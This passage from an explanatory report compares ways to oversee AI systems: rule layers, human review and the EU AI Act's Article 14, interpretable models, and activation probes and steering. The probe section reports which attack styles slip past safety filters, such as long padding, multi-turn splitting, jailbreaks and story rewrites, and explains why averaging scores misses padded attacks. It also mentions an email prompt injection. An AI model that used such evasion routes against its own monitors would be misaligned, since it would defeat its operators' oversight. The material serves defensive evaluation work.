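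Having only three levels also makes mistakes hard to correct. Slack says that filters may interfere with legitimate work, such as searching for security information, and offers the settings partly as a remedy. But the only level below Default is None, so a company whose security team cannot search for examples of attacks would have to give up the hate speech filter as well. A separate switch for each category would avoid this but make the menu longer.

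Administrators can at least measure how strict their chosen level is. They could collect 200 real questions from their staff, try them at each level and count the refusals. They would have to repeat the test from time to time, because the vendor controls the filters and can change them.

### Who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, people tend to blame the person who was nearest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator can similarly absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little power over what happened.

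One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had had little chance to practise because of automation. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on them. She argues that the design of the whole system had made those mistakes more likely.

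A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In March 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone, but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

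Vasquez could probably have stopped the car if she had been watching the road. But Uber had designed her job, which was to watch a machine that rarely needed intervention, and people are bad at that. Elish's idea partly fits the case, because Vasquez was the only one to face criminal charges, though she did deserve some of the blame.

An approval request can create a crumple zone too. If a developer approves a command that deletes a database, the log records the approval, but not that it was the developer's sixtieth request of the afternoon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is meant to prevent this by requiring that someone responsible be able to understand the system. If a company knows that its reviewers miss nineteen of every twenty dangerous commands, it can hardly claim that they control the ones they miss.

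### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy, such as a European bank's loan model, but not systems that detect financial fraud, such as the bank's fraud model.

The company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

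- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for signs of malfunction
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

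These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

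A rule layer alone could not satisfy Article 14, because the article requires oversight by "natural persons". But the layer can supply much of what those people need. The Act allows providers to build oversight measures into the system, so a bank's software might refer borderline applications to a loan officer, show which limit an applicant has exceeded, and include a switch that returns all lending to the old written rule. The bank still doesn't comply if no one understands the model's limits or can reverse its decisions.

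It is less clear that appointing a person achieves the article's purpose. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to notice errors and resist automation bias, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch. The loan officers might have the training, the authority and an override button, and still accept nearly every score. The bank could test this by mixing deliberately wrong scores into their work, with a safeguard to protect real applicants, and counting how many the officers correct. Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they rely on human oversight.

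## Does looking inside the module give more control than rules around it?

Article 14 requires overseers to interpret a system's output correctly, which is hard when nobody knows how the system produced it. An operator could replace the black-box module with a model people can read, describe the module in simpler terms, or inspect the numbers inside it while it runs. These methods differ in whether they detect a bad decision, whether they let the operator change it, and whether they keep working on unfamiliar inputs.

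### Using a model that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and banks should use models simple enough to read. One of her examples predicts whether someone released from custody will be arrested within two years:

```
if      aged 18–20 and male                      → arrest
else if aged 21–23 with 2–3 earlier offences     → arrest
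else if more than 3 earlier offences             → arrest
else                                             → no arrest
```

A learning program called CORELS found this list in data from Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list with the lowest sum of the error rate (the share of wrong predictions) and a small penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

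A court can work out how any edit to this model would change its predictions. If the court deletes the first rule because it objects to treating men and women differently, the prediction for a 19-year-old man changes to "no arrest" if he has no earlier offences but stays the same if he has four. The court would still need data to find out how many more predictions would be wrong after the edit, and whether the model works outside Florida.

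Short models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. COMPAS, which US courts use for the same purpose, needs more than 130 inputs. If staff get 1 input in 100 wrong, about 73 per cent of its forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent for a model with three inputs.

Rudin reports that the short list is about as accurate as COMPAS. This shows that the courts gained no accuracy from COMPAS's secrecy. It doesn't show whether a readable model can match a complex learned one, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it is apparently a black box only because it is secret.

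Her other cases do. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The team gained more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. One team instead entered a readable model that added up separate contributions from the applicant's details, and it performed as well as the black boxes.

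Rudin suggests this is because a limited set of data usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy. The more such models there are, the more likely at least one is readable. This is plausible for loans and bail, but it doesn't guarantee that an accurate, readable model exists for a particular task, and finding one can take a lot of computing and expert time.

The argument is much weaker for images and language. A single pixel means almost nothing, unlike a column in a bank's table, which records something like income or debts. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs and calculates its answer from the similarities. It might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are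 based on.

People can inspect the comparisons and notice a foolish one. But a learned network still calculates how similar two heads are, and nobody can read from its parameters why it scored one pair highly. Rudin offers no readable model that writes text, and no such model seems to come close to current chatbots. Her advice therefore suits the bank's loan model better than its chatbot or a car's cameras.

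### Correcting one concept

Engineers can make part of an image system readable by having it estimate named concepts before it gives an answer. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, one network estimates the concepts from the image, and a second model calculates the answer from those estimates alone. They tested this on knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of birds, with concepts such as wing colour. The models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and they became more accurate when people corrected wrong estimates.

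Suppose a car uses such a model to decide whether to stay stopped for a school bus. (The numbers are invented.) The first network estimates three concepts between 0 and 1, and the second model combines them:

```
score = 2 × bus + 2 × red lights flashing + 2 × stop arm out − 3
```

The car stays stopped if the score is above 0. In bright sunlight, the network estimates 0.98 for the bus, 0.20 for the lights and 0.10 for the arm. The score is 1.96 + 0.40 + 0.20 − 3 = −0.44, so the car would drive on. A remote worker sees that the lights are flashing and changes the estimate for the lights from 0.20 to 1. The score rises to 1.16, so the car stays stopped.

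An end-to-end model has no number representing the bus's lights for a worker to change. Where a worker can change such a number, the correction applies only to this bus. The network will miss the next bus's lights in the same sunlight unless engineers retrain it. The correction also helps only if the worker is right, and the worker in Austin who answered "No" was wrong.

A worker can correct only the concepts on the list, which has no entry for a crossing guard holding up a sign. The estimates may also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. When engineers train both stages together, the difference between 0.20 and 0.23 in the first network's output can encode something else about the scene, such as how dark it is. Replacing the estimate with 1 then removes that information too, which makes the effect of the correction harder to predict.

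### Explaining the decision afterwards

Many operators keep the black box and build a second, simpler model that imitates it, which engineers call an explanation. Rudin objects that an explanation can't be completely faithful, because one that always matched the original would make the original unnecessary. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, the operator doesn't know which 10 per cent it gets wrong.

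The small network that decided on loans at the beginning of this report shows how this happens. Someone might explain it by saying, "The bank refuses applicants whose debts exceed 44.4 per cent of their income plus 1,450." This is always right for incomes below about 37,000. By this explanation, an applicant with an income of 60,000 and debts of 30,000 would be refused, because her limit would be about 28,100. But in the network, a is 0.4 and b is 0.3, so her score is 1.3 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.48, and she passes. The explanation left out b, which hardly matters until incomes are high. A bank that tested the explanation only on applicants with incomes below about 37,000 would find no errors.

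An explanation can also match a model's predictions while relying on different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses age and criminal history instead. If COMPAS does not use race, it cannot be corrected by removing race from its inputs.

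For images, a common kind of explanation highlights the parts of the picture that influenced the answer. The highlighting can show that a network relied on the background of a photo instead of the dog in it, but not how the network used the highlighted parts. In Rudin's example, the highlighted areas for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are almost the same. None of these explanations changes a decision by itself.

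### When a partial description is enough

An incomplete description can still be useful to someone who knows what to look for. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) compares two policies for a financial regulator. The regulator could permit only simple models that it can read in full, or it could permit complex models and set conditions on a simple description of each one. The description is a linear regression, the weighted sum of a few chosen variables that comes closest to the model's scores. The regulator fixes those weights, and the lender decides everything else.

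For example, a lender's model might use two unrelated facts, whether an applicant has defaulted before and whether she has a credit line secured on her home. People with such a credit line repay more often in normal times, so the model adds 5 points for it. The regulator worries about recessions, when they repay less often, and wants the model to subtract 5 points instead. A description of the model based on the credit line would reveal this disagreement, while one based on past defaults would not. If the regulator saw the disagreement, it could require the model to subtract 5 points.

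Blattner and colleagues prove when the second policy is better for the regulator. Let f be the model the lender would choose freely and r the one the regulator would choose. Permitting complex models is better if and only if:

```
the part of (f − r) that the description misses
    <  the part of r that a simple model misses
```

Both sides are average squared errors. So the regulator should permit complex models when its disagreement with the lender is easier to describe than its own ideal model. In the example, the credit line accounts for the whole disagreement, so the left side is zero. Requiring simple models is better only when the disagreement is large or complicated, or when a simple model would do nearly as well.

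The regulator should therefore choose the variables for the description that best predict where it and the lender disagree, even if others would summarise the model more completely. Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 US credit files with cards opened in 2012. The complex models used 518 variables, while the simple models and the descriptions used five. The regulator wanted a smaller gap between the approval rates of minority applicants and everyone else.

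| Model | Approval gap, percentage points | Error in predicting repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no conditions | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, description summarises the scores | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, description targets group differences | 0.04 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 0.1142 |

With the targeted description, the gap almost disappeared, and the model still predicted repayment better than either simple one. This does not necessarily contradict Rudin, because the simple models here were linear regressions on five variables, and the readable model in the FICO contest was much more flexible. The table shows that very strict simplicity makes predictions less accurate, but not whether a better readable model would have done as well as the complex ones.

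The description gave the regulator control because the regulator attached a condition to it that the lender had to meet before using the model. To set such a condition, the regulator has to know about the disagreement beforehand. A regulator who targets racial gaps may learn nothing about a fault that affects people who have recently moved house. The test also used held-back files from the same sample, so it can't show whether the gap would stay closed for later borrowers.

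### Reading the numbers inside

A language model calculates thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. Activations change with the input, unlike the parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. In the bank's small network, a and b are activations.

A linear probe estimates from the activations whether a text has some property, such as being a request for help with a cyberattack. If the activations are h₁ to h_d, the probe calculates:

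```
s = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + w_d·h_d + c
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))
```

Engineers fit the weights w and the constant c to labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged. Suppose there are only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 1.2, 0.4 and −2 and a constant of −0.3. Then s is 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and p is about 0.67. For a longer text, the simplest probe averages the scores of all tokens before calculating p. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the language model has already computed the activations.

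Companies already use probes as filters. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their experiments informed the probes Google runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The internal detector in the Anthropic filter design that uses the least compute is also a linear probe. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second classifier.

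The Google team also measured how well probes work on inputs unlike their training examples. The table gives the share of attacks missed by three detectors: the simplest linear probe, an improved probe, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers asked to judge each request.

| Kind of attack | Linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
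| Request inside a very long text | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Request spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Request using a known jailbreak | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Request rewritten as a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe fails on long texts, which were missing from its training, because it averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose ten tokens of an attack score 5 each and every other token scores −1. The average is 2 in a text of 20 tokens but −0.4 in a text of 100, so enough harmless text around an attack makes the probe miss it. Anyone who tested the probe only on short requests would have thought it adequate.

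The improved probe averages scores over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average, so its score stays at 5 however long the text is. But the longer a harmless text is, the more likely a probe is to flag it by chance. One design that kept only the highest-scoring tokens caught every attack in long texts but also flagged 82 per cent of harmless long texts.

Combining a probe with a language model worked better than using either alone. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the least certain 8 per cent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than when Flash judged every request, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Kramár and colleagues also report a combination with a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. They concede that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the filter.

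Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) are more optimistic. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, they argue that a language model's activations already show whether a prompt is harmful. They trained a small six-layer network to read the activations of LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, and report F1 scores of 99.1, 82.7 and 83.5 out of 100 on three collections of labelled texts. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that are flagged.

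The 99.1 comes from a part of its collection that leaves out the prompts designed to evade safeguards. On the other two collections, the detector did about as well as separate guard models several hundred times its size. But the guard models' scores came from other papers, and Khatri and colleagues trained and tested their detector on the same collections, which probably helped it.

Khatri and colleagues also argue that a probe has an advantage because attackers can't see the activations. That makes an attack harder to design, but an attacker can still reword a request until one version gets through. In the Google tests, attacks rewritten as stories got past the improved probe more than 40 per cent of the time, and writing them didn't require seeing the activations.

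### Changing the numbers inside

Researchers can also change the activations while the model runs, which they call steering. Suppose the bank subtracts 0.5 from a after the network calculates it. The applicant who scored 1.11 now scores 0.46 and passes. In this network, the effect on everyone else is easy to work out because the last step is a plain sum. Every score falls by 0.65, which has the same effect as raising the bank's limit from 0.5 to 1.15.

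To steer a language model towards a subject such as the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers need a direction, meaning an amount to add to each activation. One method compares the average activations on texts that mention the bridge with those on texts that don't:

```
direction       = average with the bridge − average without it
new activations = old activations + strength × direction
```

If the averages for three activations are 2, 1 and 0 with the bridge and 0, 1 and 1 without it, the direction is 2, 0 and −1. Adding this direction makes the model's internal state more like its state when the bridge comes up, so the model is more likely to write about bridges. Many layers then process the changed activations, so nobody can work out the reply beforehand the way the bank could with its scores. If the strength is too low, little changes, and if it is too high, the text may stop making sense.

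*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of steering with asking for a concept in the prompt. It used two sizes of Google's open Gemma 2 model and collections of 500 concepts. The models answered ordinary instructions, and another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The combined score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scored 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any rating made the combined score zero, even if the answer included the concept but ignored the instruction.

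Prompting was the best way to steer the model towards a concept, and retraining it on examples came second. Methods that use the model's activations, including one that takes the difference between average activations, were best at detecting a concept. Internal directions were therefore more useful for recognising concepts than for controlling what the model wrote.

Sparse autoencoders did poorly at both tasks. These networks learn large numbers of directions in a model's activations without labelled examples, and researchers then have to work out what each direction represents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that much of the problem was how the directions were labelled. They matched directions to the tags that people had given Stack Exchange posts, and chose a separate steering strength for each direction. Steering then performed almost as well as a common form of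 retraining, but still worse than prompting.

Their procedure discarded directions that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept only the 50 best matches for each set of posts. The results therefore show what the best directions can do. An operator who wants to control one particular subject may find no good direction for it.

Jørgensen and Hansen also object that the comparison may be unfair to steering, since the developers trained these models to follow instructions. That training is a reason for operators to use prompts today. The better argument for steering is that it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. An attacker can send an email telling an agent to ignore its instructions, but the email can't remove a number that the software adds to the activations, though it may still change the reply in other ways. AxBench used ordinary instructions and measured whether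 a subject appeared. Most operators want to keep a subject out, even when someone is trying to bring it in, so AxBench's results don't settle which method they should use for that.

### A probe with a threshold is another rule

A probe only produces a number. The operator has to choose a threshold and an action, such as "withhold the reply if p is above 0.5", before that number can affect what a user receives. This is a rule layer, like a filter on the text. Its input is activations instead of words, and its trigger condition depends on fitted weights.

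The operator therefore still has to decide how to weigh false positives against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by counting a false positive on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack. Another operator might reverse those priorities and get a very different filter from the same probe.

But a probe depends more on the particular module than a text filter does. Retraining the language model doesn't change the words in a sentence that a filter checks, but it may completely change the activations that a probe reads. If it does, engineers have to refit the probe and repeat the tests, because its old weights no longer match what the activations represent. Steering directions have the same weakness.

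Looking inside the module can give a rule a better trigger, as the improved probe did for attacks hidden in long texts. For a decision based on a table of meaningful facts, a readable model gives more control than either looking inside a black box or putting rules around it, because people can predict what an edit will do. For language, the operator still needs rules, and better triggers mainly help whoever runs the model. A bank that rents a chatbot over the internet usually receives only its text, so it can't fit a probe or add a direction, but it can still block the chatbot from sending money.
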